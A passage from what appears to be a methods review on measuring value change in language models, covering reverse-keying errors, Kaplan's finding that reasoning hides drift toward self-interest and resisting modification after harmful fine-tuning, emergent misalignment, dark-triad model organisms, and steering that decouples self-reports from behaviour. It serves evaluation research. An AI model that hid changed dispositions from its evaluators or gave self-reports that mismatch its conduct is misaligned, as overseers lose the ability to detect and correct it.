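| Invented result | What the reasoning now concludes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both moved | It is worth paying more | 4 |
| Only the answer moved | It is not worth paying more | 4 |
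| Only the reasoning moved | It is worth paying more | 2 |
| Neither moved | It is not worth paying more | 2 |

If both the reasoning and the answer changed, the model may have come to care more about animals. Or it may have learned to imitate the training text, including its reasons, or to say whatever makes a good impression. It may also choose 4 because of something unrelated, such as a new habit of agreeing, and write reasons to match. Changing the factor that the model describes as decisive would help to expose reasons written to match the answer. Questions on subjects absent from the training text would help to expose imitation.

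When only the answer changed, the most mundane explanation is that the model misread the scale. A model that takes 1 to mean "strongly agree" will answer 4 when it mildly disagrees. Asking for the answer in words instead of numbers would show whether it did.

A researcher may also have scored a reverse-keyed item backwards. In that case the model's raw answer agrees with its reasoning, and only the recorded score conflicts with it. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, found this mistake in their own earlier study, which compared language models playing Lithuanian employees with real employees. The file of human answers already had 13 reverse-keyed items flipped, but nobody had flipped the models' answers. On "I usually resist new ideas", people averaged 4.14 after the flip, while GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.97 without it. Flipping the model's average gives 4.03, close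 to the human one.

Correcting the error raised the scores of all 36 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė rescored and moved GPT-5.4-mini from first place to tenth. The same mistake on the invented scale would turn pattern A, in which every scored answer rises by half a point, into six rises and two falls. The scale score would reach only 3.25, and the two falls would look like item reversals. Reading a few lines of the model's reasoning on those two items would reveal the mistake.

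A third explanation is that the model learned an output without the reasons for it. Nie and colleagues trained models on ratings alone, which does not train a model to change the arguments it writes. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, to train models to answer questions about images, such as where one object is relative to another. Accuracy rose, but the models' reasoning increasingly disagreed with their answers. Adding a reward for agreement between the two fixed this, although training became unstable when the researchers also included misleading examples.

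These questions had correct answers, so the researchers could tell whether the reasoning or the answer was wrong. When they started a model's reasoning with a false claim, some models' reasoning continued to support it, but the models still chose the correct option. In those cases, the answer was better evidence of what the model had detected in the image. Value questions have no answer key, so a rule of always trusting the reasoning over the rating, or the reverse, would be a guess.

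If only the reasoning changed, the change may have been too small to alter the most probable answer. The model may also have learned the vocabulary of the training text without changing its view. Or it may now give animals more weight, but not enough to outweigh other considerations, in which case its values have changed a little.

A model's stated reasons also vary more than its answers do when its values haven't been changed. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning switched on and off. Each model gave a verdict and picked one of six labels, such as "utilitarian", for the ethical framework it had used. Switching reasoning on changed the verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios and the label in 9% to 19%.

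Much of that difference could be noise. When Madur asked the same question three times with the same settings, the verdict varied in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and the label in 4 to 22. There are also six labels to switch between but only two verdicts. A researcher who reports that a model's reasons changed therefore needs a null test for the reasons as well as for the scores.

A lasting change in a model's reasons should eventually change some of its answers. Suppose a model used to oppose hurting animals because it is illegal and now opposes it because animals suffer. Either reason would lead it to oppose beating a dog, but only the new one would lead it to oppose a painful practice that the law allows.

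If neither the reasoning nor the answer changed, the obvious explanation is that the intervention failed. There may also have been too few questions to detect a change, or the answers may already have been at the end of the scale. There is now good evidence that reasoning before answering can also hide a real change.

### Unchanged answers from a changed model

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained models on known amounts of harmful advice and measured how much their answers to unrelated questions changed. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has a reasoning phase before it answers, which users can switch off. The other, Llama 3.1 8B, has no such phase.

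Each training set had 6,000 medical questions with answers. Kaplan replaced between 1% and 100% of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones and called this share the *dose*. A control model was trained only on correct answers, a dose of 0%.

Kaplan tested the models on three batteries of questions. One had 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would turn down resources that its task did not need, and another had 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Kaplan asked each of these 60 questions in six wordings. The third battery had 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. The models answered in free text, and another model decided whether each answer was *aligned*, for instance whether it declined the extra resources. *Drift* is the change in the percentage of aligned answers compared with the control model.

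A preliminary run had shown that an overall score could hide a large change on one kind of question. Across seven kinds of question, training on harmful advice lowered the share of aligned answers by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. On the self-interest questions alone, the share fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions on the two topics where the share had changed most, because effects chosen for being large tend to shrink when measured again. On the new questions, the share fell by 12 points.

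For the null test, every version of every model answered all the questions twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, which is what chance would produce. The test could reliably detect a drift of about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on and about 8 points with reasoning off, where the answers varied more.

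| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest drift, Qwen with reasoning (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest drift, Qwen without reasoning (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest drift, Llama (points) | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
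| Harmful medical answers, Qwen without reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

Qwen's answers barely changed with reasoning on until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, they changed steadily as the harmful share rose, although the 4.7-point change at 25% could be noise. At 75%, a researcher who tested only with reasoning on would have found no drift and could have ruled out one larger than 3 points. The same weights gave 30 points fewer aligned answers without reasoning.

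The control training also made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. Without reasoning, the version of Qwen trained on correct medical advice refused 31 percentage points fewer than the original model, and the equivalent version of Llama refused 19 points fewer. Anyone who compared the harmful versions only with the original models would have attributed these losses to the harmful advice.

Reading the transcripts would not have revealed the change at 75%. Kaplan had the end of the reasoning scored the same way as the answers. On self-interest questions, the reasoning and the answer disagreed in 10 of 350 cases for the control model and 11 of 349 for the model with a 75% dose. So in the 75% model, the answers had hardly moved, they followed from the reasoning, and the reasoning looked fine. Mismatches became more common only at 100% (27 of 335), and in 22 of these the reasoning was aligned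 but the answer was not. These counts are rough because the scoring method was not designed for reasoning.

At 75%, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5, even though the model usually had not finished when the software cut it off. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots, or with one sentence repeated, reduced the drift from 23 points to 15. Kaplan treats this result as exploratory, but it suggests that having a reasoning phase, whatever it contains, may account for part of the effect.

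Kaplan offers three explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore the effects of the developer's original safety training. Finally, reasoning raises the share of aligned answers in every version, which leaves less room for differences between versions near the top of the scale.

Kaplan thinks the lack of room explains only part of the effect. Converting the percentages to log-odds supports this at the 75% dose, where the drop is about 1.7 without reasoning and only 0.3 with it. At the 100% dose, the drops are 2.2 and 1.7, which are much closer together than 43 and 12 percentage points. So at the highest dose, reasoning may have hidden less than the percentages suggest.

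These results call for caution because both models are small and the sudden drop at 90% is based on only one training run each at 90%, 95% and 99%, though the three runs agree. The fine-tuned versions of Qwen also ran out of tokens before answering at least once on 30% to 40% of the questions. Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again. When the software instead cut off the reasoning after 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drift of about 4 points appeared at 75%, so the reasoning had hidden not quite all of the drift.

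### Whether the reasoning is part of the disposition

Kaplan describes the change as present all along, with reasoning keeping it out of the answers. One could object that the reasoning is part of the model's disposition. If someone feels an urge to grab the last piece of cake, thinks for a moment and leaves it for a friend, we don't usually say their real values are greedy. On this view, the model with a 75% dose still has its old disposition as long as it reasons, and switching the reasoning off creates a different system.

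Kaplan also measured how far the model's internal activations moved in a direction associated with power-seeking. At 75%, this reading had moved 71% as far as at 100%, just like the answers without reasoning. But Kaplan took the readings with reasoning switched off, before the model had written anything, so we would expect them to match the answers without reasoning. They don't show what happens once the model starts to reason. Training on correct advice also moved the reading, by about twice as much as the harmful content then added, but it didn't make the model's answers on self-interest any worse.

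It is true that answers without reasoning are not especially good evidence of a model's real values, but this does not show that nothing changed. A disposition is a stable tendency across formats and situations, and a model that behaves as before only when it has a few hundred tokens to think has lost some of that stability. This matters in practice because operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money. The most accurate description is that the harmful advice greatly changed the model's answers without reasoning and changed its answers with reasoning by at most a few points. Saying only that its values changed, or that they did not, omits one of these results.

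To detect such a difference, a researcher has to test the model with reasoning on and off, both before and after the intervention. The earlier tests are needed because turning reasoning on can change scores even in an unmodified model. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning raised models' scores by an average of 0.056 for hedonism and 0.047 for achievement, and slightly lowered the score for power. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* found that reasoning had little effect on a quality it calls warm restraint. Of the 11 models it tested with reasoning on and off, three improved with reasoning and none got significantly worse.

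The quantity of interest is

hidden change = change with reasoning off − change with reasoning on

In Kaplan's study, the control model gave 96.6% aligned answers on self-interest with reasoning and 87.8% without. At a dose of 75%, the figures were 95.4% and 57.4%. The gap between the two settings grew from 8.8 points to 38, and the hidden change is the 29-point difference.

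## Whether a changed score predicts changed behaviour

The checks described so far compare a model's answers with its other answers or with its written reasoning. Psychologists also test a questionnaire against a *criterion*, something outside the questionnaire that the trait should affect. For instance, a conscientiousness score should predict who turns up to work on time. For a language model, the natural criterion is behaviour, such as the advice it gives or the choices it makes in a task when nobody has asked about its values. If the model in the invented example really cares more about animals, it should recommend free-range eggs more often when someone asks it to plan a canteen's shopping.

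Some researchers compare many unmodified models and ask whether those with higher scores behave differently. Others change one model and check whether its behaviour changes along with its score. Only the latter directly tests a claim about changed values, as a simple equation shows:

behaviour = a + c × disposition

Here *c* is the effect of the disposition on behaviour, and *a* is everything else that makes models behave differently. Suppose *c* is 1, and the standard deviation between models is 0.5 for the disposition and 2 for *a*. Even a perfect measure of the disposition would correlate only 0.24 with behaviour across models. But an intervention that raised one model's disposition by one point and left *a* unchanged would raise its behaviour by one point.

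### Training on questionnaire answers

Nie and colleagues trained models to give the lowest rating to statements about one value, then tested whether this also changed the models' moral judgments. They used posts from the Reddit forum AITA, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value at stake and two expected verdicts, one from someone who cares a lot about that value and one from someone who cares little. In one example, the writer refuses to lend a friend a large sum. Someone who cares a lot about security should side with the writer, and someone who cares little should not. Two people checked 290 of the labels and mostly found them reasonable.

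A model could judge the writer in the wrong, not in the wrong, or neither. The index of transfer is

gain = change in P(low-commitment verdict) − change in P(high-commitment verdict) + 0.5 × change in P(remaining verdict)

A shift of 10 percentage points of probability from the high-commitment verdict to the low-commitment one counts as a gain of 20. Compared with control models trained on unchanged ratings, the average gain was 5.1 for Falcon 3, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 and 18.5 for Qwen 3. Qwen's gain is equivalent to a shift of about nine percentage points. This effect is real but modest for a model whose ratings had fallen by 2.57 points on a six-point scale.

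Five of the seven values with enough posts transferred in all three models, but conformity transferred in none. Although its ratings fell on new statements too, its gains were between −2.4 and −3.6. Nie and colleagues noticed that about three quarters of the conformity statements contained words like "follow", "obey" or "rules", and had GPT-4o rewrite them to describe active choices. The gains then rose to between 2.0 and 3.6 in all three models. Rewriting statements about benevolence, universalism and self-direction to emphasise restraint reduced their gains. So the wording of the training statements affects whether a changed rating carries over into moral judgments.

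A model trained to give low ratings might simply become harsher in its verdicts. The control models do not rule this out, because they did not learn to give more low ratings. The rewriting results count against it, since both versions of the conformity training taught low ratings but only one produced a gain. A better check would test the model trained on security with posts about other values, where its verdicts should shift much less if it has not simply become harsher.

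Training a value upwards worked less well, perhaps because the models already rated most values highly. The average shifts in the intended direction were 0.6, 3.6 and 2.1. Many claims about changed values concern increases, so this weaker result is more relevant to them.

Nie and colleagues also had the models play text adventures in which players earn points and can harm others. Models trained to rate achievement low scored fewer points in all three cases. Training on power had no consistent effect, and Llama even took more power-seeking actions. The power statements were mostly about authority, wealth and recognition, which is not quite what the games count as power-seeking.

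The main results are averages for each value, so they don't show whether the conformity ratings fell evenly across statements. Without the ratings for individual statements, we can't tell whether those ratings could have predicted that conformity would not transfer.

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) needed much less training data. They turned published questionnaires on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy into training examples by pairing each item with the most extreme answer. The Machiavellian set had only 36 items. They edited some items so that half the answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", which prevents a model from learning the trait by agreeing with everything. They trained seven models this way, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3.

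On a questionnaire with none of the same items, the Machiavellian models averaged 4.22 out of 5 for Machiavellianism, compared with 2.73 for the original models. They also endorsed harm in 54% of dilemmas where neither moral rules nor good consequences could justify it, up from 22%. In a game that rewarded lying, they lied in an average of 1.43 out of three trials, up from 1.03.

Lulla and colleagues conclude that the models generalised instead of memorising the items. The dilemmas and the game support this better than the new questionnaire does, because a model could learn to answer all such questionnaires like a villain. However, the increase in lying was fairly small, and even in the dilemmas and the game, the models only gave a number in response to a hypothetical situation.

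The training also changed traits other than the intended one. Models trained on narcissism items scored higher for Machiavellianism (3.81) than for narcissism (3.69), so saying only that they became more narcissistic would be too narrow. Here too, the main results are averages for whole subscales, which could hide items that moved the wrong way.

### When narrow training makes a model broadly harmful

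Training a model on narrow, flawed examples that express no values, such as insecure computer code, can also make it harmful on unrelated topics. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, asked whether such models describe themselves accurately.

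In one study, researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to undo the effects by training the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured three things on a scale from 0 to 1: how harmful each model's answers to 320 provocative prompts were, which options it preferred in hypothetical situations, and how harmful it considered itself.

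| Models trained on trivia, average of three sizes | After wrong answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Preference for harmful options | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 |

The original models scored near zero on all three measures, so training on wrong trivia answers changed both what the models wrote and how they described themselves. The training data contained no questionnaire answers, so the models could not have learned their self-ratings directly. This is some of the best evidence that a model's self-ratings can follow a real change in its behaviour.

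The recovery was less even. The largest model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18. Judging from the averages, the two smaller models' harmfulness fell only from about 0.67 to 0.56, although their self-ratings and stated preferences improved. Someone who monitored only the smaller models' self-reports would have greatly overestimated the repair.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Vaugrante and colleagues generated ten answers to each provocative prompt and kept only the most harmful. A model that occasionally gives a harmful answer can therefore score badly, even though "mostly harmless" would be an accurate self-description.

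The reported correlation between self-ratings and harmfulness across 15 models is 0.79. The 15 include original, damaged and repaired models, so large differences between these groups could produce the correlation even if self-ratings did not track smaller differences within each group.

A standard moral questionnaire reflected the change in behaviour less well than the direct self-ratings did. After training on insecure code, the models gave more harmful answers, but their average questionnaire profile moved further towards the moral outlook of the original models. A researcher who saw only this average could have concluded that the models' morals had become firmer. Vaugrante and colleagues attribute the mismatch to ambiguous items.

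### Personas that change the self-description

Prompts produce the clearest cases of a changed score without changed behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either agreeable or good at self-regulation. They tested whether someone could tell from a model's scores alone if it had been given a persona.

It was easy to tell from the questionnaire whether a model had received a persona. In one version of the agreeable persona, scoring one standard deviation higher on agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had received the persona by about 52 (e^3.95), with its other scores held equal. The behavioural test for this persona measured sycophancy by having the model answer a moral dilemma, then showing it the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. One standard deviation more sycophancy multiplied the odds by 1.03, so it gave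 almost no information about whether the model had received the persona. The self-regulation persona had no significant effect on how many cards a model turned over in a gambling game.

Three ways of writing the personas gave similar results, although sycophancy increased significantly with one of them. The study's main weakness is its choice of behaviour, since an agreeable person might be warm and helpful without giving up a moral judgment. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues did not test whether the personas made models kinder in conversation. Their result is therefore strong evidence that an agreeableness score doesn't predict this kind of sycophancy, but weaker evidence that the persona changed only the self-description.

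*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used a broader criterion, based on 104 real questions from chatbot users and people seeking advice, with 520 possible responses. Earlier research had linked many of these responses to values by asking 681 people how closely each one matched their own thinking and comparing these ratings with their value scores. Song and colleagues calculated how probable each response was for eight open models, which shows what the models would tend to write without asking them to describe themselves.

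Two versions of the PVQ ranked the ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the ranking from the longer version correlated only 0.31 with the ranking from the response probabilities. The gap widened when a prompt gave the model a persona with an age, gender, education or political orientation. The model's PVQ scores then moved in the same direction as the differences between real people in 62 of 80 comparisons, while the response probabilities did so in 40 of 80, as expected by chance.

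This study also comes closest to connecting item coherence with behaviour. On the 40-item PVQ, the value an item was about explained on average 53% of the variation in its score, compared with 23% for random labels. For the response probabilities, it explained about 4%, the same as random labels. The models could usually identify which value a questionnaire item was about, but almost never which value a realistic response was about. Song and colleagues plausibly suggest that the models recognise an item's topic and answer all items on that topic alike.

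However, their measure of behaviour may be too crude to detect values. The probability of a long passage depends heavily on its length and vocabulary, which could hide any effect of the values it expresses. The formula as printed also averages responses that correlate negatively with a value together with those that correlate positively. If the dataset contains negative ones, this repeats the mistake of leaving reverse-keyed items unflipped. Length is less of a problem for the persona comparison, which compares each response with itself.

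### Steering the score and the behaviour separately

A model's questionnaire answers and its behaviour in a task could disagree simply because the prompts differ. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, addressed this problem by adding the same steering direction to a model's activations during both. They used four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, two questionnaires and two gambling tasks. In one task, the model chose how many cards to turn over, and in the other how far to pump up a balloon that might burst.

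Some directions came from descriptions of people, such as someone who "seeks thrills and adventure". These directions affected self-reported risk-taking more than random directions of the same size did in 31 of 40 tests, but they did not affect actual risk-taking more than random directions did in any of 40 tests.

Directions built from the model's own choices in a task, by contrast, changed risk-taking in all 16 tests but had only weak effects on the questionnaires. Only 7% of the effect carried over to the other gambling task, so a direction that made a model turn over more cards barely made it pump the balloon further. A change in behaviour on a single task therefore isn't proof of a changed disposition either.

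Directions built from explicit instructions, such as to take maximum risks in the card game, often changed both the model's score and its behaviour. Much of this effect came from superficial cues about quantity, like "as many cards as possible". When Kocielnik, Song and colleagues removed such cues from the directions, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. They also combined two directions to make a model report taking more risks while actually taking fewer, or the other way round, and succeeded in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

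The study is a strong argument against assuming an intervention that changes the score must also affect behaviour, although its models are small and risk-taking is not a moral value. The steering was identical in both settings, so a mismatch between personas or prompts cannot explain the result.

### More exploitation without more deception

A change can also affect some kinds of behaviour and not others. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Llama 3.3 with three features, which are directions that an automatic method finds in a model's activations. They chose the features that differed most between answers given as a ruthless manipulator and as a kind person. They tested the model on a questionnaire about dark traits and on 12 situations in which it rated how likely it was to act in a certain way.

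The average for the 12 situations rose by 0.77 points, from 1.38 to 2.15 on a five-point scale. Berg and Lulla report this as an effect of 10.6 standard deviations. The effect is so large because they divided the rise by the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same model, which was less than 0.1. It shows that the rise was not sampling noise, but it doesn't measure how far the average moved along the five-point scale.

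They also published changes for individual items, which few of these studies do.

| Situation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Report a colleague's error for personal advantage | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Take credit for the team's work | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Let a useful misunderstanding continue | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Retaliate after a public insult | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Let a colleague take the blame | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hide a car's defect from a buyer | 1.0 | 1.0 |

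As in pattern C of the invented example, a single trait cannot easily explain these changes. Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception depend on separate mechanisms in this model. If so, the uneven results across items reflect a real but narrow change.

Both deception items started at 1, the bottom of the scale, so a weak tendency to deceive might not have shown. But their scores could rise. When Berg and Lulla told the model to be Machiavellian, its average over the 12 items reached 4.83, and that average could not have exceeded 4.33 if the two deception items had stayed at 1.

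Their other evidence on deception is much weaker. In a game where the model could mislead another player, its answers did not change under any condition, including the Machiavellian prompt. But the model also recommended the same option when the researchers swapped the payoffs, so the game can't show whether the model had become more willing to lie for gain.

Berg and Lulla also tried three features found by searching for words such as "narcissistic". These raised the questionnaire score from 2.56 to 2.96 and left the model's responses to the 12 situations almost unchanged. They also raised the share of moral dilemmas in which the model endorsed harm from 20% to 46% or 56%, depending on the type of dilemma. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that the features changed only the self-report. However, steering away from the dark traits also raised these shares, to 40% and 36%. Berg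 and Lulla did not test random directions, which would have shown whether any steering has this effect.

The 12 situations also may not measure behaviour at all, because the model rated hypothetical actions from 1 to 5 after a prompt that described the task as a personality questionnaire. The item pattern is a good reason to suspect a narrow change, but confirming it would require tasks in which the model actually exploits someone.

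### Comparing unmodified models

Questionnaires written for humans might fail to predict how language models behave because they ask about traits that don't matter for models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five reliable scales, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93.

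Contreras then collected 2,500 open-ended answers from the same models and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five characteristics. The models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with these ratings across the five scales (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

Noisy human ratings can't fully explain this. The ratings' reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, which would still allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Raters agreed most about how guarded a model was, but self-reported guardedness correlated −0.14 with their ratings. Verbosity was the only trait on which self-reports and ratings showed some agreement, with a correlation of 0.40, and that figure is very uncertain because it comes from 25 models.

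The new agree-disagree items were consistent with one another, but not with items in a different format. Contreras had also written items that described a scenario and offered four possible responses. The models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on the agree-disagree items about the same topics (average correlation of −0.07), a mismatch that Cronbach's alpha had not revealed.

Using other language models to judge behaviour can hide a weak link between a model's self-reports and its behaviour. On a scale about adapting to the user and engaging with requests, self-reports correlated 0.53 with ratings from three AI judges but 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was only just significant, and Contreras did not correct for testing several scales, but it is still a reason to have people check some of the answers before concluding that a score predicts behaviour.

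Models that score better on a questionnaire sometimes behave worse. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. They compared the sexism scores with bias in reference letters for men and women, and the racism scores with differences in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black and white users. Both correlations were negative, so models that gave less sexist or racist answers tended to show more bias in the corresponding task. The questionnaires had still passed a common validity check, because their scores correlated with one another as psychological theory predicts.

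Neither study changed a model, so neither shows that a changed score would fail to predict changed behaviour. They do show that a reliable questionnaire with a sensible pattern of correlations can give very little information about how models act.

### Asking in the same conversation or a separate one

Self-reports predict behaviour in some studies and not in others. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined two possible reasons in 11 models: how specific the questions are, and whether the model can still see its answers when it acts.

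Broad personality scores predict specific behaviour poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Questions about a particular action predict it better, and people's answers about whether they intend to do something correlate at about 0.47 with whether they do it. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues therefore compared a standard personality questionnaire with specific questions, such as whether the model intends to turn cards over carefully in the game.

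They varied the temperature, the random seed and the instructions, then checked whether settings with higher self-reports also produced more of the behaviour. Scores on the personality questionnaire did not predict behaviour, even when the task followed in the same conversation. The table shows the results for the specific questions. Stability is the correlation between a measure taken in the combined conversation and the same measure taken separately.

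| Behaviour | Prediction, same conversation | Prediction, separate conversations | Stability of self-report | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking with cards | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The sycophancy result shows that a single conversation can be misleading. The self-reports stayed fairly stable, but removing the questionnaire from the conversation changed the behaviour. Qwen 235B's sycophancy with the questionnaire correlated −0.96 with its sycophancy without it, so the settings in which it conformed most after answering the questions tended to be those in which it conformed least without them. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues conclude that the questions influenced the behaviour, which fits the data well.

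Honesty was more stable. In classical test theory, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With the stability figures as rough substitutes for reliabilities, the limit for honesty is √(0.81 × 0.45) = 0.60. The observed correlation was 0.53, so the self-report predicted behaviour nearly as well as this limit allows.

Implicit bias was stable too, but the prediction had the wrong sign, because models produced more stereotypes when they reported a stronger intention to avoid them. The paper treats this as consistent with theory, since people who try hard to suppress a bias can show the same reversal. It is still a serious problem for a researcher who wants to use the score, because a rise in reported good intentions would come with worse behaviour.

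Averages also hide large differences between models. Only 2 of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive relationship between self-report and behaviour in separate conversations. Adding personas made self-reports more stable in three quarters of the cases but didn't create such a relationship in any of the other nine.

These results explain part of the disagreement among studies. A score predicts behaviour better when the questions match the behaviour closely, which may be why training on achievement affected a game about earning points. The behaviour also has to be stable outside the conversation. A persona given only in a prompt may change how the model describes itself without affecting a task that depends mostly on other cues.

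Studies also differ in how much their tests of behaviour resemble a questionnaire. Training by Lulla and colleagues and steering by Berg and Lulla readily changed models' ratings of hypothetical actions. Open-ended answers and choices in gambling tasks often did not change when the score did. The harmful answers of emergently misaligned models are an important exception, because nobody had asked those models to rate anything.

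A before-and-after study needs separate conversations for the questionnaire and the task. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model only to agree that animal suffering matters. If the model answers the questionnaire and then plans a canteen menu in the same conversation, its answers may lead it to recommend higher-welfare eggs. The researcher would then see both the score and the behaviour improve, but a customer who never gave the model a questionnaire would get the same menu as before fine-tuning.

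### Two errors

A researcher who sees coherent item changes may accept a value change that doesn't affect behaviour. In pattern A of the invented example, every scored answer rises by half a point, which is the best pattern a researcher could hope for. But if the model still recommends the same eggs, it may have learned only how someone who cares about animals fills in a questionnaire. This is a realistic danger, because in the PVQ answers that Song and colleagues collected, items about the same value agreed with one another without any matching pattern in the models' likely responses.

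A researcher can also make the opposite error and reject a real change because the items moved unevenly. In pattern C, only the answers about farm animals rise. If the model now recommends free-range eggs far more often but still ignores the welfare of fish, its behaviour has changed in the same area as its answers. Berg and Lulla's steered model may be such a case. If it is, a researcher who dismissed its higher score because the deception items stayed at 1 would overlook that the model has become more willing to exploit people.

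How often either error occurs is unknown. None of these studies reports a test of whether item-level incoherence predicts that a change will fail to transfer to behaviour. Song and colleagues compared the coherence of questionnaire items with the coherence of responses, but didn't ask whether models with less coherent items showed less transfer. Kaplan's behavioural batteries can't test this either, because they measured drift on questions about behaviour without a matching value questionnaire.

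The experiment would not be hard to run, because Nie and colleagues already have three models and seven values with enough Reddit posts, which makes 21 combinations. A researcher could calculate how unevenly the ratings of individual statements changed in each combination, then correlate this unevenness with the gain on the posts. With so few combinations, the correlation would have to be below about −0.43 to be significant at the 5% level, and combinations that share a base model are not fully independent, so a convincing test would need more models. It should also compare combinations with similar average falls in ratings. Otherwise, a weak intervention could cause both uneven changes and little transfer, and unevenness would seem to predict what the size of the score change already explained.

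## Reading the checks together: a worked case

No tested formula combines the item-level checks into a verdict, but a researcher can still rule out the simplest explanations before running the tests that require more resources.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes the invented model on text about animals. The model answers the eight items twenty times before fine-tuning and twenty times after, each time in a fresh context, and single answers have a standard deviation of 0.8. Its scale score rises from 3.0 to 3.5, while a control copy fine-tuned on neutral text of the same length still averages 3.0 on every item. The researcher wants to know whether the model now cares more about animals.

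### Cheap checks first

The researcher starts with the size of the change. The change in the scale score has a standard error of 0.09 from sampling noise, so about 95% of the differences in a null test should be smaller than 0.18. The score rose by 0.5, far outside that range, and the control did not rise. With only one run before and one after, the standard error would be 0.4, and the researcher could not distinguish a rise of 0.5 from noise.

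The inquiry normally ends if the rise is within the noise or the control rises equally, because there is nothing left to explain. But large changes on individual items can cancel out in the average, and Kaplan found that reasoning can hide a change. Before stopping, the researcher should look at the items separately and test the model with reasoning switched off.

The next check is the direction in which each item moved. A fall counts only if it exceeds 0.69 points, the threshold given earlier for eight items and twenty runs. Pattern B has two such falls and pattern D has three. No single rise in pattern A reaches 0.69, but this doesn't matter because the scale score already shows that the answers rose on average.

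The researcher then separates the trait from response bias by comparing the forward-keyed items with the reverse-keyed ones. In pattern B, the estimated trait has not changed and the bias has risen by a point. If the model also agrees about a point more with statements on unrelated topics, the researcher can stop here and conclude that the model has become more inclined to agree with statements in general. Its answers give no sign that it cares more about animals.

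Proportionality is the last check that needs no new questions. Pattern A passes if the items have similar loadings. Patterns C and D fail, which rules out only the explanation that a single trait changed and nothing else did. Pattern C still fits a narrower claim about farm animals, but there is no obvious narrower claim that fits Pattern D. Because Pattern D's paired t is only 1.02, it is also unclear whether other items about animals would have risen at all.

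So far, the researcher has needed only 480 answers, from asking three models (the original, the fine-tuned one and the control) eight items twenty times each. Asking every item in five wordings would take 2,400. Someone also has to read the model's reasoning, and a test of behaviour needs new tasks and a way to score them. Doing the checks in this order saves work because the researcher doesn't run these later ones on a model that shows pattern B.

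### The expensive checks

For the models that remain, the researcher checks whether the rise appears in every wording and answer format. Rewording an item does not produce a new item, so six wordings of the invented scale would give 48 prompts but still only eight items. In Kaplan's study, answers to different wordings of a question were so similar that the variance of a comparison was up to three times as large as for independent questions. In the worst case, 180 prompts were worth about 60 independent ones.

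The researcher then compares the reasoning with the answers and has the model plan a canteen's shopping in a separate conversation. If an AI judge scores the menus, the same judge has to be used before and after the attempted change. The pass rates of two judges that Fogliato and colleagues used differed by only two percentage points, but the judges disagreed on 26 of the 120 conversations.

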